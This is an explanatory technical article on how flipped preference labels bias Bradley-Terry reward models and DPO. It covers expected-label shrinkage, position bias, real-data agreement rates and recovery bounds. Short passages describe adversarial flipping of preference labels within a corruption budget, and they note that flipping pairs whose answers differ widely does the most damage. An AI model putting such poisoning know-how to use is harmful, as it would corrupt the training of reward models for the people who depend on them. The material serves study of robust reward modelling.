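# How flipped preference labels bias learned reward models, and the error bounds on that bias

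## What is a flipped preference label?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, called the reward, which should be higher for answers people would like more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), companies adjust a language model until its answers earn high rewards. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers fit the reward model to many thousands of these choices.

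A flipped preference label records the wrong answer as the preferred one. For example, the annotator preferred the first answer, but the dataset lists the second. Flips can come from misclicks, software faults, fatigue, automated judges that favour long answers, or people with a stake in the result. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the problem, because flips shift the average label as well as adding scatter. Depending on which labels flip, the fitted reward may be too weak everywhere, or it may favour something that no annotator cared about.

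### How developers fit a reward model

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to one prompt and a label y, which is +1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and −1 if the annotator preferred the second. Each answer has a list of numerical features, such as its length or a score for accuracy. The feature difference x is the first answer's features minus the second's. If the order of the two answers is random, x averages zero over the dataset. In a linear reward model, an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features. With true weights θ*, the first answer's reward minus the second's is θ*·x.

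The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns this gap into a probability. An annotator prefers the first answer with probability

σ(θ*·x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ*·x)),

where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting then means searching for the weights θ that make the observed choices most probable. Each pair contributes a loss of −log σ(y θ·x), and the developer minimises the average loss. This is logistic regression on feature differences. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes the minimisation of this objective as the standard way to train a reward model.

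During the fit, each pair moves the weights towards the features of its recorded winner, in proportion to σ(−y θ·x), the probability that the current weights assign to the opposite label. A pair that the weights already rank correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect. A pair whose label contradicts a confident ranking, as a flipped label on a clear-cut pair does, has nearly its maximum effect.

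In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators compared chatbot answers written with and without access to the annotators' personal history. The researchers described each pair by 12 feature differences, such as the difference in the number of headings or in a score for how relevant the remembered facts were, and fitted one weight per feature to 291 pairs with clear preferences. They also fitted a constant term because they always subtracted the features of the answer written without memory from those of the answer written with it. Random order makes this term unnecessary.

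Large reward models are usually language models in which a linear layer replaces the layer that predicts words. The linear layer turns the model's internal state into one number, so the reward is linear in that state. But training also changes the state, so results for fixed features are useful for understanding neural reward models but aren't guaranteed to hold for them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It is derived from the policy (the language model, seen as a rule for choosing answers) that maximizes reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a reference model. For that policy, the reward of an answer equals β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels in the difference between the rewards of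 two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts this difference, the implicit reward gap, into −log σ in place of the explicit gap.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies this loss under label noise for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to a normalising term. The implicit gap is then β(θ − θ₀)·x, where θ₀ is the reference model's weight vector. A theory of flips in linear rewards therefore also covers this form of DPO.

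### A vote for the worse answer is not yet a flip

Suppose answers differ only in quality and length. In each pair, the quality difference q is +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if the second is, and the length difference l is +1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The two differences are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Annotators prefer the better answer with probability 0.9 and ignore length. The quality weight w must therefore satisfy σ(w) = 0.9, so w = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and the true weights for quality and length are (2.20, 0). A fitted length weight clearly different from zero would represent a preference for longer or shorter answers that no annotator had.

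In this two-feature example, one judgement in ten favours the worse answer. These judgements are not errors. The Bradley-Terry model predicts them, and their frequency determines the size of the fitted quality weight. At the true weights, nine judgements in ten each pull the quality weight up with a force of 0.1, and the tenth pulls it down with a force of 0.9, so the forces balance. If the judgements favouring the worse answer were removed, the better answer would win every time, the loss would keep falling as the quality weight grew, and the fit would have no finite solution.

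A flip is a further event, after the judgement. In the definition that Chowdhury and colleagues use, the annotator's preference first comes out of the Bradley-Terry model, and the recorded label ỹ then reverses it with probability ε, the flip rate, where ε lies between 0 and ½. (At ½ the records are coin tosses.) With a flip rate of 10%, a hundred pairs from the two-feature example split on average like this:

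| | Recorded as judged | Recorded the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator picked the better answer | 81 | 9 |
| Annotator picked the worse answer | 9 | 1 |

The dataset lists the better answer as the winner in 82 pairs and the worse answer in 18. Nine of those 18 labels are flips, and the other nine correctly record votes for the worse answer. A tenth flip is among the 82, where a vote for the worse answer was recorded as a vote for the better one.

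With a mis-click or a software fault, the two steps actually happen. A tired annotator makes only one hurried choice, so the unflipped label is hypothetical, meaning the choice the same person would have made with full attention. The algebra is the same in both cases, and someone who has only the dataset can't look up the unflipped label in either.

Annotators are also poor at noticing a reversal after the fact. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some wrote justifications that drew on the rejected answer. Asking annotators for reasons as a quality check would therefore catch few flips. The experiment doesn't measure how often flips happen on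 their own, because Wu chose how many trials to swap.

Wu also cites a real example of a recording error, a scoring bug in the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Uniform, content-dependent and adversarial flips

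Uniform flips affect every pair independently with the same probability ε. Careless clicks on a two-button screen come close to this if annotators are equally careless on every pair. Randomized response, a technique for protecting the privacy of people who answer sensitive questions, produces exactly uniform flips. The software reverses each choice with a fixed probability before it leaves the annotator's device, so nobody who reads the record can be sure what the annotator chose. With ε = 0.25, a recorded vote for the first answer is three times as likely from someone who chose that answer as from someone who chose the other, so the record is some evidence of the choice, but the annotator can still plausibly deny it. The designer of such a scheme sets ε and so knows it exactly. For every other cause of flips, the rate is unknown and hard to estimate from the labels.

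Content-dependent flips have a rate ε(x) that varies with the two answers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, define the same idea for single rated answers, as the probability that the recorded rating differs from the true one given the prompt and the answer. They expect more errors where prompts are complex or ambiguous, and the causes they list include tired annotators, inattentive crowd workers and language models that, as judges, favour verbose answers with factual mistakes. In the two-feature example, a judge that favours verbose answers might flip 20% of labels when the better answer is the shorter one, and none when it is the longer. The overall flip rate is again 10%, but the longer answer now wins 58% of the recorded comparisons, where unflipped labels would give 50%, so the fitted reward model can learn to favour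 length.

Adversarial flips are made by someone who sees the dataset and chooses which labels to change, up to a corruption budget α, the largest fraction they can change. A contractor with write access could do this, as could a group that coordinates its votes on a public site where visitors rate chatbots. The choice follows no probability model, so an analysis has to allow for the worst set of changes within the budget. A dataset can also contain both adversarial flips and privacy noise, and some robust methods are designed for that combination.

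### How many labels are wrong in real data?

No one has a direct count of flipped labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, explains that preference data come with no ground truth to check a label against. Researchers instead measure how often people agree and how often a fitted reward model ranks a pair against its label.

People often disagree about which response is better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labeled HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, and 72.6% among the labelers who produced OpenAI's training data. Wu's participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Expertise and extra time do not obviously raise agreement. In *GDPval*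 (2025), a benchmark of professional work, specialists spent over an hour on the average comparison and agreed with each other in 71% of cases.

People also sometimes contradict their own earlier choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated one answer much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better. With so few repeats, the overall rate is uncertain by at least ten percentage points in either direction.

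Published agreement also depends on which annotators' scores are kept. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a set of rated answers, up to five people scored each item and the curators kept the scores of the three who agreed most. This and other measures raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 on weighted kappa, a scale that corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 on the same scale for 40,476 pairs. That is high, but it does not mean that two annotators pick the same winner 89% of the time.

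An agreement rate of 68% can arise with or without flipped labels, so it does not show that a third of the labels are wrong. Suppose that in every pair a recorded label favours the better answer with the same probability p, and that two records of one pair are independent. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p = 0.8. Annotators produce this value of p if they prefer the better answer 80% of the time and no labels flip, if they prefer it 90% of the time and one label in eight flips, or if they always prefer it and one label in five flips.

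It is optimistic to assume that annotators err independently. If response length sways all of them, they will agree on the wrong answer, and agreement will rise as the labels get worse.

Labels can also differ because people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted cases of disagreement by hand and traced many of them to answer layout, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. A reader who likes short answers and votes for one has not mislabelled anything, though a single reward function cannot fit both that reader and one who likes long answers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes, and counts disagreement that stems from beliefs and experience as signal. Some pairs may have no right label. The trained annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2*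 (2025) repeatedly found pairs that were too ambiguous or context-dependent to label with confidence.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* relabelled 155,577 human comparisons with a language model, and the model's labels matched the human ones in 68.12% of cases. The paper calls this the model's accuracy, which treats the human labels as correct. The mismatches could include errors by the human or the model, as well as genuine differences in judgment.

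The second substitute uses reward models to look for suspicious labels. Wang and colleagues trained ten of them on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the gap between the recorded winner's score and the recorded loser's. The average gap was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning the loser scored higher. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. A reward model trained only on the pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing those pairs' labels before training improved its performance.

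This is good evidence that many of the labels favour an answer that most judges would call worse, but weak evidence that those labels are flipped. In the two-feature example, a perfect reward model gives a negative gap to one pair in ten even when no label has flipped, because the annotator preferred the worse answer in those pairs. A reward model trained only on these pairs will also do worse than chance.

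In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed every label where the model scored the rejected answer above the preferred one. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 training pairs, and 20% of those in TL;DR, which has 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained a language model by DPO on each version of the data and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare its answers with those of the model before preference training. With the reversed labels, the win rate rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR.

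Each test set had 4,000 prompts, so a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The gain on TL;DR is no larger than this error, while the one on HH-RLHF is well above it.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversal corrected more wrong labels than it introduced. If they are right about HH-RLHF, more than half of the labels in the reversed quarter were wrong, or over an eighth of the dataset. The wrong labels include sincere votes for the worse answer as well as flips. Part of the gain may also come from something other than corrected errors. The reversal makes the labels more consistent with one another, and so easier for a small model to fit, and one language model's verdicts may resemble another's more than they resemble the original annotators'. So neither 25% nor 20% is a measured flip rate.

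Pan and colleagues used other detection software, the Cleanlab library, to flag probable label errors in five public datasets. It flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP, another human-labelled set, but only 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 3.58% of HelpSteer and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Their method classifies each answer as good or bad without comparing it to the other answer in the pair. It may well flag a correct preference label when an annotator has picked the better of two poor answers.

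## How do flips change the label a learner expects to see?

The flip rate in real data is uncertain, but the effect of any given rate on the average label is easy to calculate. If the annotator prefers the first answer of a pair with probability p = σ(θ*·x), the unflipped label y has an average, called the expected label, of

m(x) = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 = tanh(θ*·x / 2).

Without flips, the expected label is near +1 when almost everyone would pick the first answer, near −1 when almost everyone would pick the second, and 0 when people are evenly split.

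Now suppose the label flips with probability ε(x), which may depend on the pair but not on which answer the annotator picked. The recorded label ỹ equals y with probability 1 − ε(x) and −y with probability ε(x), so for a given y it averages (1 − 2ε(x))y. Averaging over the annotator's choice as well gives

E[ỹ | x] = (1 − 2ε(x)) m(x).

Flips therefore shift the expected label by −2ε(x)m(x). The factor of 2 arises because each flip moves a label by two units, from +1 to −1 or the reverse. In the two-feature example, the expected label is 0.8 when the better answer comes first. A flip rate of 10% lowers it to 0.64, which matches the 82 wins and 18 losses in the table of recorded votes.

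In terms of probabilities, the same identity is q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, where q is the probability that the record favours the first answer. Chowdhury and colleagues use a single rate for all pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the rate vary from pair to pair and estimate it from features that stay the same if the answers swap places, such as their average length and the absolute difference in their lengths.

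At a fixed flip rate, clear preferences shift the most and ties don't shift at all. If 99 of 100 votes favor the first answer, a 20% flip rate moves about 20 votes to the second answer and almost none back. In a tie, 10 votes move each way and cancel out.

### When votes for one position flip more often

The two kinds of label may also flip at different rates. Suppose a +1 flips with probability a and a −1 with probability b. The recorded label then averages 1 − 2a after a vote for the first answer and 2b − 1 after a vote for the second. Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives

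E[ỹ | x] = (1 − a − b) m(x) + (b − a).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the equivalent formula for the probability of a positive label, with flip rates that can vary between examples. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) applies it to preference pairs. Menon and colleagues assume that a + b is below 1. If the sum is 1, the recorded label has the same distribution whatever the annotator thought.

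Because +1 means "the first answer won", the constant b − a biases the label towards one presentation position. When annotators are closely split, this bias can change which answer appears to be preferred. Suppose a fifth of votes for the first answer flip and votes for the second never do. The expected label is then 0.8m − 0.2. If 60% of annotators prefer the first answer, m is 0.2 and the expected recorded label is −0.04. The second answer therefore wins 52% of the records, even though neither flip rate is near one half.

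Position bias is common in language model judges, and its direction varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports the opposite bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the order randomized, it chose the second answer over 60% of the time, while humans did so almost exactly half the time.

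When the order of the answers is random, m averages zero over the dataset, so the average recorded label estimates b − a. A judge that picks the second answer 60% of the time has an average label of −0.2, so a − b = 0.2. But this average doesn't determine the sum a + b, which sets how much the preference signal shrinks. For example, a = 0.20 and b = 0 give the same average as a = 0.35 and b = 0.15.

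Randomizing the order of the answers removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost signal. Each answer comes first half the time, so the constant raises its expected label as often as it lowers it. Averaged over both orders, a given answer's expected label is 1 − a − b times its unflipped value, as if every label had flipped at the rate (a + b)/2. For the judge that picks the second answer 60% of the time, this rate is at least 10%. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* likewise shows that reward modelling can treat asymmetric preference noise as symmetric.

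If a developer always lists a new model's answers first, the constant does not cancel, and the position raises or lowers the new model's rating. Randomizing the order also does not correct a judge's preference for long answers, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

### Reward gaps shrink unevenly

For a single pair, the logistic loss is lowest when σ(fitted reward gap) equals q, the probability that the record favours the first answer. Qu and colleagues derive this for DPO's implicit reward gap. Without flips, the best-fitting gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the annotator's preference. With flips, it is ln(q/(1 − q)). This assumes that the gap for each pair can be set freely, which a linear reward generally doesn't allow.

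With a flip rate of 20%, three pairs change as follows:

| Probability of preferring the first answer | Probability in the records | Expected label, before → after | Best fitted gap, before → after | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.41 → 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.48 | 2.20 → 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.98 → 0.59 | 4.60 → 1.35 | 29% |

Flips shrink every expected label to 60% of its size, but they shrink the gaps by very different proportions. Near a tie, the gap is roughly proportional to the expected label, so it shrinks by about the same factor. The size of a large gap depends on how rarely the worse answer wins. In the last row, flips raise the worse answer's share of wins from 1% to 20.6%, so most of the evidence for a large gap disappears.

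Flips also cap the best fitted gap at ln((1 − ε)/ε), because the second answer would win a fraction ε of the records even if annotators never preferred it. The cap is 1.39 for a flip rate of 20%, 2.20 for 10% and 4.60 for 1%. Even a 1% flip rate affects clear-cut pairs, reducing the gap of 4.60 in the last row to 3.90.

The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with one another. Suppose answer A beats answer B by 2.20, and B beats C by 2.20, so A beats C by 4.39. With 20% of labels flipped, the first two gaps become 1.05 each, but the gap between A and C becomes 1.34 instead of 2.09. No assignment of rewards produces all three gaps. So even if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the recorded labels generally don't, and the fitted rewards can only approximate the gaps.

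Not all annotation noise has this effect. In the simulations of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), an annotator picks the answer with the higher reward with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the reward gap and β sets the annotation quality. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect accuracy. The wrong choices, which the paper calls label noise, are the ordinary randomness of the Bradley-Terry model with every reward multiplied by β. Halving β halves every gap between these scaled rewards, and the gaps stay consistent with one another.

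*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models position bias differently, as a fixed offset that each judge adds to the log-odds of the answer shown first. Its dataset contains over 410,000 judgments from 21 language-model judges, collected in both display orders. With an offset of 1, the first answer wins 73% of ties, but the offset rarely reverses a clear preference. Averaging the win probabilities over both orders shrinks log-odds gaps of 0.41, 2.20 and 4.60 to 0.32, 1.85 and 4.17. The closest pair loses the largest share of its gap, and the averaged gap has no ceiling.

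Cai and colleagues point out that these averages still don't generally fit a Bradley-Terry model. They avoid the distortion by estimating the offset along with the scores. This requires knowing which answer came first, so the order is worth recording even when it is random.

### Why one half is the threshold

When votes for both answers flip at the same rate ε(x), flipping multiplies the expected label by 1 − 2ε(x). If ε(x) is below one half, this factor is positive and the expected label keeps its sign. At one half, the factor is zero, so either answer is equally likely to be recorded as preferred, however strong the annotators' preference. Above one half, the factor is negative, and the recorded votes tend to favour the answer that annotators like less.

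The corrected loss of Xu and colleagues changes in the same way. A pair with an estimated flip rate of one half does not affect training, and a pair with a higher rate pushes the policy towards the recorded loser.

The threshold applies to each pair separately, so a low overall flip rate doesn't guarantee that every pair is below it. If 60% of labels flip on a tenth of the pairs and none flip elsewhere, the overall rate is only 6%, but the recorded labels favour the wrong answer on that tenth.

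Menon and colleagues prove that if the flip rate is below one half everywhere, even if it varies, the rule that most often predicts the unflipped label also most often predicts the recorded one. But the result assumes a model flexible enough to represent any rule, so it may not hold for a linear reward, which uses the same weights for every pair.

Flips leave only the threshold at even odds unchanged. Suppose a developer wants to keep pairs on which at least 75% of annotators would agree. With a flip rate of 20%, the equivalent cutoff is 65% agreement in the recorded labels, so applying a 75% cutoff to those labels would discard many pairs the developer wants to keep.

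A learner can't tell from the labels alone whether the flip rate ε is above or below one half. Replacing ε with 1 − ε and p with 1 − p leaves q unchanged, so a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped looks the same as one with the opposite preferences and 80% flipped. This is why *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which fits the uniform-flip model to recorded preferences, describes the rate as identifiable only below one half. The assumption that most labels are correct has to come from outside the data.

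### Errors concentrated near ties

When the flip rate is below one half, the expected label still favours the answer that most annotators prefer. But if the rate differs between pairs, flips can change which pair appears to have the stronger preference. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the first answer in one pair and 70% do in another. If 30% of labels flip in the first pair and none in the second, the recorded labels favour the first answer 66% and 70% of the time, so the weaker preference looks stronger.

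Menon and colleagues give conditions that rule this out. When both labels flip at the same rate, it is enough that the rate depends only on the strength of the preference and never rises as the preference gets stronger. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder examples. The evidence for it is hard to interpret, because annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model also contradict themselves more often on close pairs, even without flips.

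Flips near ties also shift the average label less than flips on clearer pairs. Suppose the better answer has a 60% chance of winning in half the pairs and a 90% chance in the other half. Flipping 20% of all labels at random lowers the expected label for the better answer by 0.20 on average. If the same number of flips all fall on the close pairs, the average drop is 0.08.

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, examines what this means for a policy trained directly on comparisons, without a reward model. The policy makes several attempts from the same starting point, and each action gets credit according to how often its attempt beats the others. The unflipped label is simply the sign of the true difference in outcome, so m is +1, −1 or 0. Yu's Proposition 4 applies the expected-label identity to three kinds of noise:

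- Independent flips multiply the expected update, meaning the average change to the policy, by 1 − 2ε. At 25% flips it is half as large but has the same direction. The scatter of the individual labels does not shrink with it.
- If the flip rate never rises with the difference in outcome, a larger true difference never produces a smaller expected label. Clear comparisons keep almost their full weight.
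- Position bias adds a term that depends only on the order of presentation. If the order is unrelated to the actions, the term averages out of the update.

Near-tie noise can change the direction of the expected update because it gives narrow wins less weight relative to clear ones, although better outcomes never earn less expected credit than worse ones. Yu's proposition therefore doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that near-tie noise and position bias leave the expected update "unchanged". Yu defines position bias as a probability β that the first item wins regardless of the outcomes. In the two-rate formula, this means a = 0 and b = β, so the useful part of the signal is multiplied by 1 − β.

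Yu tested the prediction on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with about 25% of labels flipped. The average final score was 262 with clean labels, 258 with near-tie noise and 250 with position bias, but only 70 with independent flips. A second version of the method subtracts a learned model's prediction of each comparison's result, which reduces scatter in the updates without changing their expected value. This version scored 259 under independent flips, so the halved signal was enough to learn from once the scatter was reduced.

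The pattern was less clear on Acrobot, where the policy swings up a jointed arm and scores closer to zero are better. The second version averaged −86 with clean labels, −101 with independent flips and −142 with position bias. One of the ten position-bias runs failed badly, and the 95% interval of ±93 is too wide to tell which kind of noise did more harm.

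## How do uniform flips change a linear reward estimate?

Uniform flips multiply the expected label of every pair by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. A linear reward has to fit all the pairs with one set of weights, so the effect on the weights depends on the fitting method. With least squares, the weights shrink by that same factor and keep their direction. With logistic regression, which developers normally use, they usually shrink further and can turn towards the wrong features.

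### Labels enter through one vector

Take a dataset of n pairs, multiply each label by its feature difference, and average:

c = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ) / n.

The product yx is the winner's features minus the loser's, whichever answer came first. So c, the label-feature covariance, is the average amount by which winners exceed losers on each feature. In the two-feature example, where annotators pick the better answer 90% of the time and ignore length, c is (0.80, 0).

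A feature can have a large entry in c just because it is correlated with another feature. If annotators prefer accurate answers and accurate answers tend to be long, winners will tend to be longer even if no annotator cares about length. The covariance-based estimate Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences, corrects for this correlation. It equals the coefficients from a least-squares regression of the labels on the feature differences.

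The logistic estimate comes from setting the slope of the average logistic loss to zero. Each pair contributes yx σ(−yθ·x) to this condition. Because y is either +1 or −1, σ(−yθ·x) equals (1 − y tanh(θ·x/2))/2, and the contribution becomes (yx − x tanh(θ·x/2))/2. The contributions sum to zero when

average of x tanh(θ·x/2) = average of yx = c.

The expected label under weights θ is tanh(θ·x/2), so the left-hand side is the value of c that θ implies. Logistic regression finds the θ whose implied c matches the recorded c.

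Both estimates therefore use the labels only through c. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, prove this for a whole family of losses. For the logistic loss, the step is

log(1 + e^(−yz)) = ½[log(1 + e^(−z)) + log(1 + e^z)] − yz/2,

where z = θ·x. The part in brackets doesn't contain the label. Averaged over the dataset, the last term is −θ·c/2. The square loss splits in the same way, but the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, does not.

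Flips can bias either estimate only by changing c, so two datasets with the same pairs and the same c give the same weights even if thousands of their labels differ. Reversing the label of pair i changes c by −2yᵢxᵢ/n, which is larger when the two answers differ more. An adversary with a limited number of flips can therefore do more damage by choosing pairs whose answers differ a lot.

### The covariance-based estimate shrinks without turning

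Every term of c contains one label, so uniform flips shrink each term by the factor 1 − 2ε on average:

E[c̃] = (1 − 2ε)c,

where c̃ is the covariance computed from the recorded labels. Flips leave the features, and therefore Σ, unchanged. The covariance-based estimate averages (1 − 2ε)Σ⁻¹c, so its bias is exactly a fraction 2ε of the estimate from unflipped labels. This holds for any features and any pattern of preferences. It doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model.

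With 20% flips, the covariance-based estimate in the two-feature example falls from (0.80, 0) to (0.48, 0). The length weight stays at zero on average because flips reverse wins for long and short answers equally often.

The estimate from any one dataset also varies around these averages. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of each weight is about 0.01, small compared with the drop of 0.32 in the quality weight. Collecting four times as many pairs halves the standard error but doesn't change the drop.

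In a small dataset, random error can still change the estimate's direction. With 100 pairs, the length weight has a standard error of 0.10, which is an eighth of the quality weight without flips and a fifth with them. To determine the direction as precisely as without flips, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%.

Shrinking all rewards by the same factor doesn't change how they rank answers. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson use this idea in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015), where they call a method robust if uniform flips at any rate below one half don't change its accuracy on unflipped labels in the limit of unlimited data. They credit Manwani and Sastry (2013) with showing that least squares is robust in this sense. But the size of the reward still matters if a developer converts reward gaps into preference probabilities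 or weighs the reward against a penalty for changing the policy.

### When the covariance-based estimate has the right direction

Uniform flips preserve the estimate's direction, but that direction can be wrong even without flips. Σ⁻¹c isn't generally proportional to the true weights θ*, because it is a linear fit to expected labels that follow the curve tanh(θ*·x/2), and such a fit can get the features' relative weights wrong.

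The directions agree when the feature differences have an elliptical distribution, meaning that the surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids centred on zero. The Gaussian is the best-known example. In the simplest case, x has no preferred direction, so among pairs with the same reward gap, the parts of x at right angles to θ* average zero. Because the expected label depends only on the gap, these parts contribute nothing to c, and c points along θ*. Rescaling the axes gives the general elliptical case, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ undoes the rescaling.

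For Gaussian features, a result called Stein's lemma gives the length as well:

Σ⁻¹c = kθ*, where k is the average slope of tanh(gap/2) over the dataset.

The slope is ½ for a tie and falls towards zero for clear-cut pairs, so k is always below ½. If the reward gaps have a standard deviation of 2, k is 0.30, and 20% flips reduce it to 0.18. Even without flips, the covariance-based estimate is much shorter than θ*, because it measures changes in the expected label, while θ* measures changes in log-odds.

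Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, study this estimator for items with Gaussian features. Their constant, 4 times the average slope of the win probability, is twice k because they use the covariance of single items instead of the covariance of differences. They estimate the covariance from items that appear in none of the comparisons, so its errors are independent of the labels.

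In real preference data, the same answer can appear in several pairs. Those pairs are not independent, so the usual formulas for sampling error don't apply. Kadıoğlu and colleagues prove as their main result that the estimate still converges to a positive multiple of the true weights. For a fixed accuracy, the guarantee requires a number of items roughly proportional to the number of features. The number of comparisons per item must also grow with the number of features and with a power of the logarithm of the number of items.

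Kadıoğlu and colleagues also simulated datasets in which 20% or 40% of the labels contradicted the true ranking. The angle between the estimated and true weights kept falling as the number of items rose from 300 to 30,000. However, they produced the label errors by flattening the logistic curve, which puts most of the errors on close pairs, so these were not uniform flips.

*Robust 1-Bit Compressed Sensing and Sparse Logistic Regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) covers uniform flips directly. Compressed sensing means recovering a long list of numbers, most of them assumed to be zero, from a few measurements. In the one-bit version, each measurement gives only a sign, + or −. Learning reward weights from pairs is the same problem when only a few features matter, with the label as the sign.

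Their method finds the vector θ that maximises θ·c within a set of allowed vectors. The set limits the vector's length and can favour vectors with few nonzero entries. For correlated Gaussian features, they measure a vector's length by the spread of the reward gaps it produces. If the length limit is the only constraint, the best vector is a rescaled version of the covariance-based estimate.

Plan and Vershynin assume only that the expected label is some function of θ*·x, which can be unknown, and that it correlates positively with θ*·x. The logistic curve meets both conditions, and still does after uniform flips at any rate ε below one half, because the flips multiply it by 1 − 2ε. Given enough data, the method can therefore recover the direction of θ* at any such flip rate.

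In the bound, the number of pairs that suffices grows in proportion to 1/(½ − ε)², where ε is the flip rate. Compared with unflipped labels, that number is 25 times as large at a flip rate of 40% and 2,500 times as large at 49%.

No such method recovers the length of θ* without further information. *On generalized multinomial models and joint percentile estimation* (2012), describing work by Li and Duan (1989), explains that if the curve linking weights to probabilities is unknown, the data determine the weights only up to a constant factor. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate doesn't fully know this curve.

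The Gaussian assumption also matters for recovering the direction. Plan and Vershynin point out that for some discrete features, even perfect one-bit labels cannot determine it. Suppose each pair of answers differs by one unit in either tone or accuracy, but not both, and annotators always choose the answer with the higher true reward. We can then learn from the labels that both features raise the reward, but not which one raises it more.

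Many features of language model answers are discrete or very uneven, so their differences don't follow an elliptical distribution. For example, the number of headings is a whole number, and in many pairs both answers have the same number. Randomizing the answer order doesn't make the distribution elliptical, because it only makes x and −x equally likely, while the argument above needs symmetry around every axis.

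### When the logistic estimate keeps its direction

If the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and no labels flip, the logistic estimate converges to θ* for any features that vary in enough directions to determine the weights. Unlike the covariance-based estimate, it doesn't need elliptical features. Uniform flips remove this advantage because the recorded votes no longer follow a Bradley-Terry model. The logistic fit then has to balance errors across comparisons, and the weights it converges to depend on how the features are distributed.

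Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) state in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that if the uniform flip rate is below one half and the features are rotationally symmetric, the logistic weights shrink but still point along θ*. They cite Brillinger (1982) and Li and Duan (1989) for the underlying result and apply it to DPO.

This follows from a symmetry in the data. If we reflect every x, keeping its component along θ* and changing the sign of its other components, the dataset has the same distribution as before, because the features are symmetric and the labels depend only on θ*·x. So if the best-fitting weights had a component at right angles to θ*, their mirror image would fit equally well. The logistic loss has only one best solution, so that component must be zero.

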